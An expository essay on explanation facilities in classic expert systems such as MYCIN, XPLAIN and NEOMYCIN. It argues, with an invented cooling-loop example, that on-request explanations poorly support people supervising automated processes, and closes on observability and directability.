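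Like MYCIN, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor explained itself by translating its code and a trace of what had run, and the results were hard to read. When it found that a patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to .67, and added the condition to a third list. Three of these steps are bookkeeping, and a physician would have to guess from the "factor of reduction" that the program was about to lower the dose. The medical reason for lowering it was missing because the programmer had needed it only while writing the code and had not recorded it there. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

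His system, XPLAIN, has the computer write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The automatic programmer, called the *writer*, draws on two stores of knowledge. The *domain model* holds facts about causes and effects. The *domain principles* are general methods, each with a goal, a pattern of facts that makes the method appropriate, and the steps to take. The writer produces the check for sensitive patients like this:

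1. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a domain principle for that goal. The principle applies where some finding causes a dangerous change and a higher level of the drug causes the same change.
3. It searches the domain model for matches. Low potassium increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. High calcium has the same effect, and so does digitalis, so there are two matches.
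4. It writes one piece of code for each match. If the patient has the finding, the program reduces the dose, and otherwise it maintains the dose.
5. It keeps breaking down goals until it reaches operations that are built into the computer.

These two pieces of code don't determine what to do for a patient who has both low potassium and high calcium. The writer treats this decision as another goal to refine. For digitalis, the right answer is to make both reductions, so the writer connects the output of one piece to the input of the other.

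XPLAIN answers questions using the resulting tree of goals, called the *refinement structure*. When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the user types "why?", XPLAIN first states the goal of anticipating toxicity. It then translates the pattern that justified the step, with the facts filled in: low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. Finally, it gives the method, which is to reduce the dose. If the user asks "why?" again at the question about calcium, XPLAIN omits what it has already explained and points out the analogy with potassium. At the same question, the old advisor could only reply that its goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium.

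XPLAIN can also leave out the bookkeeping, because the steps of each method carry marks that separate medical decisions from implementation details.

XPLAIN's justification is tied more closely to the program than a stored paragraph would be, because the system's program writer used the same causal links to produce the potassium check. Having to supply these links also makes some mistakes easier to see. The old advisor treated thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities, but Swartout came to think this was wrong, since they tend to slow the body's removal of the drug rather than make the heart more sensitive to it.

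Still, if the domain model contains a false cause, the writer will build it into both the code and the explanation, and the two will agree. The justification also predates the consultation, because the writer produces the program once and the program doesn't check the causes again for each new patient. Someone who wants to know what it did for a particular patient still needs a trace.

Producing a record of a program's development also takes work. Swartout anticipated the objection that automatic programming is too hard, and he had originally planned to build the record by hand. He set aside several difficulties, including how the automatic programmer should choose between alternative implementations or recover from a dead end. By 1981 the automatic programmer had reproduced major portions of the old advisor, but not all of it.

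The Explainable Expert Systems project, Swartout's later work with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore, generalized the approach beyond digitalis. It kept the automatic writer and the record of its decisions but separated the knowledge into more types. Definitions of terms, for example, were stored separately, which gave the system material to address the sort of confusion over "stable" that XPLAIN had left aside. Southwick adds that such systems are much simpler to maintain, since engineers can change the underlying knowledge and have the program written again. As in MYCIN, the program asks for a fact, the user may ask why, and the program answers with a paragraph.

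### Why this question now

In one MYCIN consultation about meningitis, the program's questions covered, in quick succession, surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital infection, an inflamed throat, an ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. No line of thought connected these questions, though a physician might reasonably look for one. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, the order in which the programmers had entered them.

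Elsewhere the order of conditions did have a purpose. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, narrowing the possibilities as a physician would. But this plan was only implicit in the unrecorded ordering that Davis had noticed.

Davis had already written *metarules*, or rules about which rules to use. Under one of them, when a patient had a pelvic abscess, MYCIN tried rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This follows the principle of considering common causes first, but the metarule gives only the names of the bacteria and not the principle. A student who read it would learn something about pelvic abscesses but not how to approach other diseases.

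NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN for teaching, stores diagnostic principles separately from medical facts. Under one of its metarules, the program pursues any unusual causes of a hypothesis. The medical knowledge base labels certain causes of bacterial meningitis as unusual. When NEOMYCIN considers bacterial meningitis, it retrieves the causes with that label, which are gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and pursues each in turn. For a different disease, the same metarule would retrieve different causes.

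*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version of NEOMYCIN with 30 *tasks*, which are goals such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for achieving them. None of these mentions medicine. WHY moves up through the tasks and HOW moves down, much as MYCIN's commands moved through its rules. For example, if the user types WHY when NEOMYCIN asks how severe a patient's headache is, the program replies that it is trying to characterize the information it has just received, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. If the user types WHY again, it replies that its aim is to consider any recent findings thoroughly, and that the headache is a new finding.

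NEOMYCIN can explain the same task, such as testing a hypothesis, in different ways. When it asks about fever, it explains that it is testing for an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later, when testing for tuberculosis, it asks whether a biopsy has ever found granulomas (small clusters of inflamed tissue). This evidence is weaker, and it reports only that granulomas make the disease "more likely". A user can also ask for an abstract explanation, which gives the principle without details of the case such as headache or fever.

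HOW is the more useful command for learning what the program will do next. If the user asks how NEOMYCIN is deciding about tuberculosis, it lists the evidence it has already considered, the rule about granulomas it is now applying, and its next step, which is to consider any recent findings. MYCIN could list rules it had yet to try, whereas NEOMYCIN gives the next step of a plan. In both programs, though, the next step is only an inference or a question.

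NEOMYCIN's explanations cover only control decisions that the programmers moved into tasks and metarules. Hasling and colleagues found that actions hidden in ordinary functions didn't fit this structure and couldn't be explained properly, so they rewrote two of these functions, one for acquiring data and one for applying rules. Their trials also suggested that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. They left for future work the questions of why a metarule had failed, why metarules came in a particular order, and what justified them. NEOMYCIN could explain that it asks a general question before a specific one, but it couldn't tell a user whether that is a good policy, which is the same problem Clancey had with the tetracycline rule.

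Making a strategy explicit can also make it more brittle. Clancey considers a programmer replacing "ask the general question first" with the conditions that justify it, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding. The program would then need data on how rare each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and it would no longer apply the policy in situations that nobody had listed.

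Two systems of the period showed their strategy without being asked. A program about welfare benefits that Southwick built in 1987 announces each topic as it reaches it. It states that it is trying to show that John is unemployed, asks two questions, reports success, and moves on to whether he is eligible for benefit, which it can establish in either of two ways. Southwick wanted the questions to seem less like a stream of unrelated demands. GUIDON-WATCH, a teaching program that ran on top of NEOMYCIN, displayed the tree of tasks and the list of current goals as the reasoning progressed. Neither system requires the user to type WHY, as MYCIN's facility did. Like that facility, though, both show a program's route through a case whose facts, such as John's employment status, don't change while the program is working.

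### Answers that allow for another question

If a program can explain something in only one way, a user who doesn't understand the explanation can't do much about it. The simplest explanation facility prints text that a programmer has stored in advance. Swartout points out that the programmer must anticipate every question, and that the computer handles all the stored strings in much the same way, whatever they say. MYCIN's templates were more flexible, but a user who repeated a question got the same answer.

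Moore and Swartout treated an explanation as something to plan. Gilbert describes how such planners work, using electronic circuits as his example. The program has a goal, such as getting the user to understand a component, and a set of *operators*, or ways of achieving it. Each operator has preconditions, actions and effects. One operator describes a component by analogy with another. Its precondition is that the program has evidence the user understands the other component, its actions are to name that component and point out the similarities, and its effect is that the program has described the new one. The planner combines operators into a network, and a text generator turns the lowest-level actions into sentences.

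The text generator needs only those lowest-level actions, but Moore and Swartout kept the rest of the network too. Suppose a program has described an AND gate by comparing it with an OR gate, and the user replies that they don't follow. The stored plan records that the last sentence was meant to describe the AND gate, that the program chose an analogy, and that the analogy relied on the user knowing about OR gates. The program can then try something else, such as describing the gate's parts. If it had kept only the sentence, it could not identify which assumption had failed. The same record lets it resume an explanation after an interruption.

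Karsenty and Brezillon (1995), in *Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, note that Moore and Swartout's planner also used the dialogue history and a model of the user to choose between operators. Gilbert doubted that user models could help much, because people type very little to a computer that would reveal what they know, so a program can at best sort them into a few crude groups. He suggests that it may be more efficient to presume that listeners know everything necessary and let them ask if they don't, which is roughly how people talk. This only works if they can ask, and most systems he knew of didn't let users interrupt while displaying text.

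Gilbert went further and argued that an explanation need not belong to the program. In his example, a program has inferred P from A, B, C and D. It assumes the user already knows A, B and C, so it offers only "P because of D". The user actually knows D and has never heard of A, but guesses that A must be true and replies, "Oh yes, P because A". The program can then infer that it was wrong about what the user knew. The user has learned A and P, and someone listening in couldn't tell which of them had explained P to the other. Gilbert therefore describes explanation as jointly negotiated and emerging from the dialogue. Clancey concedes the point in his 1993 notes. He says he did not discuss explanation as negotiation in his original article because he had viewed the program as an omniscient expert.

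Karsenty and Brezillon studied how people explain things to each other while solving a problem together, including in conversations about the design of a database. They found that an explanation can change how both partners see the problem and may lead the work in a direction neither had foreseen. Moore and Swartout's planner rests on the assumption that the program has the right interpretation and the user is having trouble reaching it. Karsenty and Brezillon instead think that there may be several valid interpretations, each based on what one partner knows about the context, and that the partners should adjust them until they are compatible.

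In the French power system, two pieces of equipment may be identical in theory but behave differently because someone adjusted their timing differently. An expert system that knows only the theory may report a fault, while the operator knows the difference is harmless and why it exists. A clearer explanation of the program's reasoning would help the operator see where it went wrong. But the program lacks information that the operator has, and MYCIN's WHY and HOW gave users no way to supply such information.

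Karsenty and Brezillon also cite a study by Darses and colleagues of conversations between an experienced network designer and several less experienced ones. The less experienced designers proposed parts of a solution and rarely asked the expert for one. The expert assessed their proposals and always justified negative assessments. Some programs already worked a little like this. Southwick describes ATTENDING, in which an anesthesiologist enters a plan for a patient and the program discusses its good points, risks and alternatives, but the clinician still decides what to do.

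The evidence for full negotiation is weaker than the evidence for the other repairs because it comes from conversations between people. Karsenty and Brezillon had not begun to build a system based on their findings. Gilbert notes that explanations are common in human conversation but seem rare when people use computers, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. He thinks people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them and they can't account for it themselves, so adding more conversational features won't help a user who isn't surprised.

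### A clearer story than the true one

The explanations described so far all keep at least some connection to how the program reached its answer. Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed loosening that connection. In their *reconstructive explanation*, an explanation program has its own knowledge of the field and treats explaining as a separate problem. It can substantially reorganize the expert system's line of reasoning and add information to argue more clearly for the same conclusion. They thought a trace suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it.

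Davis had noticed that human experts do something similar. The physicians who justified their rules slowly and tentatively were probably constructing an argument on the spot.

Suppose the car-repair program has a bad rule that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in any car more than ten years old. An old car arrives, and the program makes this diagnosis from its age alone. A separate explanation program finds from other facts that the fuel pump works but hardly any petrol is reaching the carburettor. It explains that something must be blocking the line, most likely at the filter. The argument is sound, and the mechanic can test it by removing the filter. For repairing this car, it is much better than an accurate report that the program based its diagnosis on the car's age.

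An explanation that omits the bad rule is much worse for someone checking the program, because nobody corrects the rule and the next old car with a flat battery will also get a new filter. The mistake would have been obvious to the mechanic in the trace. The mechanic may even trust the program more after reading such a sensible explanation, though it is evidence only of the knowledge built into the explanation program.

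The separate program can provide an independent check when the facts are decisive. If it can't find a reasonable route from the facts to the conclusion, something may be wrong, and with the flat battery it might well fail to find one. A trace would just repeat the bad rule. But in medicine the same few symptoms often fit several diseases, and a program that searches for an argument in favor of one of them will often find one. The program may also fail because of gaps in its own knowledge, when the original conclusion was correct.

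The other methods give up some fidelity too. XPLAIN left out bookkeeping, but the steps it kept were ones the program took. BLAH, a system by Weiner that Gilbert describes, removed whatever it assumed the user knew and then rearranged the rest into smaller explanations. Clancey's infection story added steps that were true of the disease but that MYCIN had never taken. Clancey also gives the example of medical students, who have long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

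Students can accept that because they are trying to remember the rule, not check whether it is right. A physician deciding about one patient may prefer a good independent argument to a faithful account of a clumsy program. An engineer judging whether the program will be right about the next patient needs to know how it reached its conclusion about this one. A system can serve both the physician and the engineer if it keeps the trace as well as the reconstructed argument, and labels the argument as a reason to believe the conclusion rather than a report of how the program reached it.

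## Why answers on request fall short for supervision

A person supervising a running process often can't finish reading an explanation before the situation changes, though a physician or an engineer working on a case usually can. Johannesen and colleagues argue that the explanations typical of expert systems are poorly suited to *dynamic fault management*, which is finding and handling faults in a process that has to keep running. A mechanic can switch off an engine before removing its fuel filter, but an anesthesiologist whose patient's blood pressure is falling has to look for the cause while keeping the patient alive.

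The background to the argument is a NASA study, *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost et al., 1991), which Woods and Johannesen co-authored. The study evaluated NASA's intelligent systems for managing faults in real time and reported the first results of a multi-year project. Its recommendations covered the intelligent systems, their user interfaces and a way of developing the two together. A companion guide for designers, with the same title, explains what it means for such a system to be a "team player" and describes design problems that make a system less reliable or harder to use.

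In *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) based a new view of the user on the NASA work, treating the user as one subsystem in a larger system of people and programs. Designers must then work out which activities and information will help the people and programs coordinate, a different task from designing displays and controls.

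In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) uses an imaginary computer consultant to criticize an older view. The user consults the program much as they would MYCIN, and when they ask for an explanation, the program usually justifies its solution. Woods objects that this design uses the person as an interface between the machine and its environment.

The case against relying on such a facility for supervision has five premises:

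- A person has to notice something before asking about it.
- The answer looks back at a decision while the situation moves on.
- Asking and reading take the most attention when the person has the least to spare.
- The answer describes the program's inferences, but a supervisor needs to know its activities, their effects and its intentions.
- Understanding what a program is doing doesn't by itself give a person the means to change it.

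All five could be true even if every explanation were accurate.

### A cooling loop over 150 seconds

An invented example shows where each premise matters. A pump drives coolant around a loop at 42 liters a minute, and an identical pump stands by. Two sensors measure the flow. Sensor 1 works, but sensor 2 has started to drift downwards. Engineers installed both pumps last month and forgot to update the knowledge base, which still gives the old pumps' normal flow of 35 liters a minute. A knowledge-based controller runs the loop with three rules:

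- *Sensor rule:* IF the two sensors differ by more than 5, THEN discard the one that is further from the normal flow.
- *Pump rule:* IF the flow is below 25, THEN the running pump is failing, so start the standby pump in its place.
- *Filter rule:* IF the flow is still below 25 after 20 seconds on the standby pump, THEN the filter is blocked, so open the filter bypass 50 seconds later.

The operator is responsible for this loop and several others.

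| Seconds | What happens | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The sensors read 42 and 36. The controller discards sensor 1, the accurate one. | Nothing prompts the operator to ask a question. |
| 110 | Sensor 2 has drifted down to 24. The controller switches pumps. | The operator sees the switch but not its effect on the flow or what comes next. |
| 120 | The operator types HOW, and the controller prints its reasoning. | Reading takes attention away from the loops. |
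| 130 | Sensor 2 reads 21. The controller drops the pump diagnosis and blames the filter. | The operator is reading about a diagnosis the controller no longer holds. |
| 150 | The operator finishes reading. The bypass is due to open at 180. | The operator may know what is wrong but have no suitable way to correct it. |

Coolant flows at 42 liters a minute throughout, so the loop never needed the bypass. If the bypass opens, it will send unfiltered coolant into the equipment for no reason.

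The answer at 120 seconds is good by MYCIN's standards. It gives the pump rule, the sensor rule, the readings and the normal flow of 35. An operator who remembers the new pumps could spot the error from the figure of 35 alone. The example is therefore a fair test of the explanation facility, since it assumes a faithful trace and a well-informed reader.

### Noticing comes before asking

Whenever MYCIN asked the physician a question, the physician had an occasion to ask one in return. The cooling controller gets its facts from sensors, so it never has to stop and ask the operator anything. For 90 seconds after it discards sensor 1, the pumps and coolant behave normally. The operator could type HOW at any time during those 90 seconds but has no particular reason to.

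*Uncommon ground*, a recent paper on explanations in smart homes and household robots, considers whether people ask for explanations because they expected the system to behave differently. Gilbert similarly holds that people want explanations when something surprises them. But supervisors can be surprised only by a visible change that conflicts with what they expect, and few operators would have an expectation about which of two sensors a controller is using at a given moment.

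An explanation facility doesn't have to wait for a question. In *Explanation, training and decision support for process control*, Khan, Kwaan and colleagues describe EXTRAS, a European project that built explanation tools for industrial plants. In its power-station application, a trainee works on a full-scale simulator while a monitoring program compares each action with the steps of the expected procedures. If the trainee departs from them, an explanation program can show what went wrong unprompted. Depending on its operating mode, the explanation program reports every violation, only the more serious ones, or only severe departures from the exercise.

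EXTRAS shows that a system can volunteer explanations. Unlike the cooling controller, however, it has the correct procedure for the trainee to follow, and Khan and colleagues note that there is almost never an alternative to recommend. It also explains the trainee's mistakes, whereas a supervisor wants to know about the machine's. If the cooling controller could have detected its mistake at 20 seconds, it could have kept the right sensor.

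The controller could instead announce every sensor it discards. Suppose a plant has 600 sensors and the controller discards each one about once a week. The operators would receive about 3.6 notices an hour, and if one discard in 50 were a mistake, they would get 49 harmless notices for each one that mattered. That might be manageable on a quiet shift, but during a fault, when many readings change together, most of the notices could arrive within a few minutes.

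In *Organization of Expert Systems*, Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) had recognized this tension in monitoring programs generally. Such a program has to raise alarms in real time and avoid false ones, even though its sensors may be faulty. Woods describes an analysis, done with Robert Sorkin, that treats an alarm program and its user as two decision makers in series. The program assesses the state of the process and alerts the person, who checks the evidence and decides what to do. The pair may perform much better or much worse than the program alone, depending mainly on how much evidence the program requires before alerting the person, and on the person's workload and way of monitoring.

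A volunteered explanation is an alert with reasons attached, so the analysis of alerts should apply to it too. If a facility only answers questions, a serious objection is that the supervisor must notice something before asking. If it volunteers explanations, the designer must instead decide in advance which of the controller's ordinary-looking steps are worth interrupting the supervisor for.

### An answer about the last diagnosis

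At 150 seconds, the operator has just read a correct explanation of why the controller diagnosed a pump fault. But the controller changed its diagnosis to a filter fault at 130 seconds. An operator who trusts the explanation may send a colleague to inspect the pump and won't expect the bypass to open.

Part of the problem has a straightforward engineering solution, which is to put a time on each answer and change the display when the controller withdraws a conclusion. In the 1970s, the Ventilator Manager already recorded the periods over which its conclusions held, which is the bookkeeping this requires. *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems* (2003) describes knowledge-based systems, embedded in larger installations, that give users advice and explanations in real time. These systems are evidence that explanation can keep pace with a process, at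 least technically, but they don't show that a person can absorb the explanations at the same pace.

People also ask each other questions in emergencies, and the answers can be useful. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reproduces an exchange from mission control during Apollo 13, taken from a history by Murray and Cox. Seventy-nine minutes after an explosion damaged the spacecraft, oxygen pressure was still falling, and Glynn Lunney, the flight director, had to decide whether to close a valve that fed one of the fuel cells. The team had already closed the valve on another, so closing this one would put two-thirds of the command module's power supply out of reach, even if the pressure later recovered.

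Lunney asked whether the pressure might be leveling off. The controller responsible for the system replied that it was falling more slowly, but that this was to be expected with less pressure left. Lunney asked several more times whether the controller was sure, and the controller checked with his support team before Lunney agreed to close the valve. None of them knew that the explosion had already shut the valves on both cells.

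The controller gave this explanation on request, under great pressure, and it seems to have been a good one. He cited the latest reading, compared it with what they should expect, and addressed a decision that Lunney had not yet made, without going through the whole chain of reasoning behind the recommendation. He knew which decision Lunney was facing because both men had been following the same emergency.

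An explanation of a past conclusion can still be useful if it includes whether that conclusion still holds. With time-stamped answers, the cooling operator would have known that the diagnosis had changed, but would still have had to read the new one with at most 50 seconds left before the bypass opened.

### Thirty seconds of reading

A MYCIN-style answer that gives two rules with their conditions, conclusions and supporting facts could easily come to 100 words, which would take an operator 30 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. The bypass is due to open 70 seconds after the pumps switch, so reading the answer takes more than two-fifths of the available time. The operator is also not watching the other loops during those 30 seconds.

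Woods and colleagues make the general point that seeking out, interpreting and combining evidence takes effort. Under time pressure, people can't wait for all the evidence, and waiting is itself a decision not to act for now. Their example is a pulse oximeter, which estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying and can be unreliable when blood flow is weak. If it shows 80%, the anesthesiologist has to work out whether the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is false. Further checks may settle this, but if the reading is accurate, the patient is in danger in the meantime.

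An answer that is quicker to read could avoid much of this delay. The controller might print "Flow low on sensor 2. Sensor 1 discarded.", which takes two or three seconds to read. It could also show the pumps and sensors in a diagram and cross out sensor 1. Davis's numbered WHY command was an early way of getting a shorter answer. The 30 seconds therefore come from one style of answer, and some of the argument against explanation in supervision applies only to long text.

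But a program that shortens an answer has to select which steps to leave out. Davis's measure of distance treats rules with a certainty factor of 1 as trivial, and a programmer might well give the sensor rule that factor. The facility would then skip the rule and report that the pump was failing because the flow was low. The operator could read this answer quickly, but it would omit the only step that was wrong.

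The designer of a general explanation facility can't make sure the short answer includes the suspect step, because the designer doesn't know in advance which step that will be. One option is to display the discarded reading permanently, so the operator can compare 42 with 24 without typing a question and waiting for the answer, although a crowded display is harder to read.

How much this reading time matters also depends on the process. Half a minute of reading would rarely have mattered to the engineers in NASA's life-support tests. The objection applies fully only where the process can do damage in about the time it takes to read an answer, or where the same person has several urgent things to watch.

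### Reasoning, activities and effects

The trace shows the cooling operator why the controller diagnosed the first pump as failing. It doesn't show whether the standby pump started properly, whether the flow changed as a result, or that the controller will open the bypass at 180 seconds. These gaps are the main reason MYCIN's style of explanation doesn't suit the coordination that concerned the NASA researchers. To coordinate with the controller, the operator needs to know what it will do next at least as much as how it reached its last conclusion.

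An explanation facility could let the operator ask about other things. The EXTRAS method covers questions about past, present and future states of the plant, about actions that someone took or should take, and about the knowledge the system relies on. One of its sample requests is "tell me what will happen if I do this". To answer that, a program needs a model of the plant that it can run ahead of real time. Khan and colleagues' power-station application did not yet have one. It relied mainly on stored procedures and responses to alarms, and it used no equations. Models for answering "what if?" were left as a possible addition.

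Huuskonen's *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge* (1997) goes further towards answering the objection. He studied power plants, steel mills, paper factories and the control systems of high-energy physics experiments, and found that staff had either too little information or too much. They particularly lacked *design knowledge*, such as why engineers had built the plant as they did.

Huuskonen classifies explanations partly by their target, which may be the physical process, the automation that controls it, or a support system such as a diagnostic program. In this scheme, MYCIN's explanations of its own reasoning all target a support system. He also separates factual, functional and strategic knowledge. For the automation of the cooling loop, a factual question might be which pump is running, a functional question what the standby pump is for, and a strategic question why the controller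 tries another pump before attributing the fault to the filter.

A program needs models of the plant's structure, behavior, functions and purposes to answer such questions. Huuskonen uses *means-end models*, which link a thing to what it helps to achieve. In the cooling loop, a pump maintains the flow, the flow removes heat, and removing heat protects the equipment. A program can follow these links upwards to explain why the pump is there, or downwards to find what protecting the equipment depends on. This resembles MYCIN's WHY and HOW, but the steps are about the plant and its purposes.

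Three prototypes put parts of this scheme into practice:

| Prototype | What it explains |
|---|---|
| VICE | The reasoning of an expert system that diagnoses faults in rotating machines at power plants |
| Justifier | Design knowledge taken from a tool that engineers use to design plants |
| Lepo | The behavior of automation logic in various kinds of plant |

VICE is the closest to a traditional explanation facility. Lepo is the strongest evidence against the claim that explanations only describe inference, because it explains the automation itself. It also combines explanation with data histories and simulation, so its designers had provided for questions a list of rules can't answer.

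Explanation facilities can therefore cover more than inference. The cooling controller's programmers could record each command it sends, each confirmation it receives and each action it has scheduled. The facility could then report that the standby pump has started and that the bypass will open at 180 seconds.

Effects are harder to cover. After the pumps switch, the controller records the flow as 24 liters a minute and falling, because that is what its only remaining sensor shows. If the facility uses the controller's stored facts to explain the effect, it will report that the new pump hasn't helped. Sensor 1 reads 42, which is evidence that the pump has helped, but the controller has stopped using that sensor. The operator needs access to readings that the controller disregards, and an explanation based on its stored facts may not include them.

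Design knowledge can also go out of date. A program like Justifier could explain that the normal flow is 35 liters a minute because the pumps in the design were rated for that. This explanation would help an operator who knows the pumps have been replaced, but it might make the false figure more convincing to one who doesn't.

### Knowing what is wrong is not enough

Suppose the operator does remember the new pumps. At 150 seconds, the operator works out that the normal flow of 35 is wrong, that the controller discarded the wrong sensor, and that nothing is wrong with the loop. The explanation has worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect. The operator now wants to restore sensor 1, but the only relevant switch on the console turns off automatic control of the whole loop. To correct one mistaken fact, the operator has to run the pumps and valves by hand while still watching other loops.

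Woods had seen the same difficulty in programs that only give advice. A user who can only accept or reject a solution has little say in how the program reaches it. He quotes Finegold's account of experienced engineers using software to lay out the wiring of computer chips. The software takes over the whole job and may leave five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer doesn't know why the program put things where it did or why it couldn't connect the rest, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning. An explanation could supply the missing reasons, but the engineer would still have to fit five wires into a layout that the program had already filled.

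In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system for troubleshooting. Woods and colleagues later used the study as evidence against systems that control the problem solving and use the person as a source of data. Such a system is designed on the premise that it can solve the problem alone if it receives the right data, which it collects through a question-and-answer dialogue. The technician's own thinking about the fault has no effect on this dialogue.

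The results showed that this arrangement was very brittle when complications arose. Woods and colleagues list several ways a case can leave the expected path. The situation may be new to the program, or special conditions may call for a different approach. The technician may carry out an instruction incorrectly, or the program may contain a bug. Each time, somebody has to notice that the standard sequence isn't working and find a way to recover. The technician is the most likely person to do this, but their only job in the dialogue is to answer questions.

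This finding only indirectly supports the claim that people need a means of intervening. It concerns who controls the problem solving, and it doesn't separate the effects of poor explanations from those of a rigid dialogue. Better explanations might have helped technicians recover sooner, or the program might have been just as brittle with them. Troubleshooting with an adviser is also closer to consultation than to supervising a controller, because the technician carries out the work rather than the program. A controller that keeps acting during the recovery would probably make matters worse.

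Responsibility adds to the difficulty. Woods and colleagues describe three ways in which a person who receives a program's advice can end up at fault in hindsight:

- The person rejects the advice, and it turns out to be right.
- The person follows the advice, and it turns out to be wrong.
- The person correctly suspects the advice but fails to solve the problem without it.

Researchers have called it a *double bind* when a person answers for the outcome without real authority over how to reach it. A good explanation might help that person decide whether to accept the system's advice. It would help less if they correctly rejected the advice and then had to find another solution with little time left.

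A study by Hirschhorn, which Woods and colleagues summarize, describes people who understood a problem but lacked the authority to deal with it. After the Three Mile Island accident, the managers of one nuclear plant required staff to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could request changes, but the process was slow and cumbersome, so they developed a "covert work system" and did what they thought their managers really wanted. Because no computer was involved, the case illustrates the gap between understanding and authority fairly clearly. More explanation of the procedures would not have given the workers permission to depart from them.

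A defender of explanation facilities could fairly object that they were never meant to provide controls. Understanding also helps people use the controls they have. Woods and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit. People given only a sequence of steps made more errors in carrying them out than people whose instructions also related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. A cooling operator with a button for canceling the bypass would likewise need some understanding of the fault to know whether to press it.

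This objection is right about what explanation contributes, but it doesn't show that a supervisor is adequately equipped once a system can explain itself. The people in Smith and Goodman's experiment had the parts in front of them and could immediately use what they understood. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, therefore ask designers to provide both observability and directability from the start.

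### Review, training and debugging

Explanations are much more useful to a supervisor once the emergency is over. The investigators of the cooling incident can spend an afternoon reading the trace, and by then it no longer matters that the controller changed its diagnosis at 130 seconds. They want the full history, including the step at 20 seconds that nobody saw. EXTRAS makes this kind of review easy by logging every explanation, including those it withholds during an exercise, and indexing them for the trainee to read afterwards.

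Reviewers need to be careful about what they infer from the trace. Woods and colleagues warn that people who know how an event ended judge the decisions that led up to it differently. A reviewer who sees the discarded sensor at the top of the page may wonder how the operator could have missed it. A separate record of what was on the operator's console at 20 seconds would show that the operator could not have seen it there.

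Explanations are also valuable in training, when an instructor can pause the simulator. The power station that Khan and colleagues describe has at least 900 procedures, some with as many as 200 steps, so trainees have a lot to learn before an emergency. They can follow links from an explanation to the relevant procedure or to a demonstration of an action. EXTRAS also lets experienced operators record how they dealt with an alarm, for others who haven't met it. Khan and colleagues don't report whether trainees who used these explanations performed better than those who didn't.

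Woods points out that a person needs expertise to recognize a bad solution from a program, and may lose that expertise by leaving the problem solving to the program. Working through a controller's past decisions could help preserve it, and so improve supervision somewhat. An operator who has seen the sensor rule fail in a simulator is more likely to suspect it at 110 seconds, without reading anything.

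Woods also noticed that companies sometimes had commercial reasons to withhold explanations. Some developers worried that competitors could build a similar system from a series of rule traces. Others feared that good explanations would make technicians so skilled at diagnosis that they could leave and compete with the firm. These worries suggest that some developers expected people to learn from the explanations, though they aren't evidence that the explanations worked.

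The rule trace is still best suited to debugging. Gilbert judged that edited traces helped with this but had limited value for most users. In the cooling loop, an engineer can follow the trace back from the pump switch to the sensor rule, find the normal flow of 35, and replace it with 42. Given the same two readings, the controller will then discard sensor 2 and leave the pumps alone.

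## What designers proposed instead

On Apollo 13, Glynn Lunney and his controller could discuss the fuel-cell valve in a few sentences because they had *common ground*. Researchers use this term for what the parties to a joint task know, and know they share, about the situation and each other's work. Designers who had given up on answering every question looked for ways to build something similar between people and automated systems, so that supervisors would have less to ask.

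### Common ground in the operating room

Suppose a senior anesthesiologist and a resident are caring for a patient during brain surgery. While the senior is out of the room, the resident gives a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure. The senior returns, sees the pressure falling, and starts looking for bleeding. The resident knows the drug is the cause but says nothing because he assumes she has read about it on the chart, and they lose a minute. If he had mentioned the drug as she walked in, she would have known the cause, and he would have known that she knew.

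That example is invented, but Johannesen and colleagues studied real anesthesiologists in the same setting. They wanted to know what it would mean for an intelligent system to cooperate with people managing a complex, changing process, so they started with people who already cooperated.

Unlike MYCIN's answer to WHY, the resident's remark would come before his colleague had a question. It could also be very short, because both of them can see the monitor and know which operation is under way. MYCIN had no record of what the physician had already noticed, so it printed a whole rule.

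A study of people can give designers a target, but it can't show that software would reach it. The resident can see his colleague walk in and guess what she has missed. A program needs another way to determine what a user has missed, and a shared screen may not provide one. During one Army exercise, an important event appeared on a large display in front of the whole staff. The brigade commander still had to call one of his staff members to make the event common ground, because he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed it.

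*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Herbert Clark's ideas about joint activity to teams in general. In their account, coordination depends on participants being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. A fairly practical test for designers is therefore whether the supervisor can say what an automated system will do next.

### Seeing and redirecting

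When people and automation perform badly together, investigators often blame human error. Christoffersen and Woods think that many of these combinations perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative machines. They want designers to give automated systems two properties:

- *Observability* is the degree to which a person can see what an automated system is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process.
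- *Directability* is the degree to which a person can redirect the system's activity while it runs.

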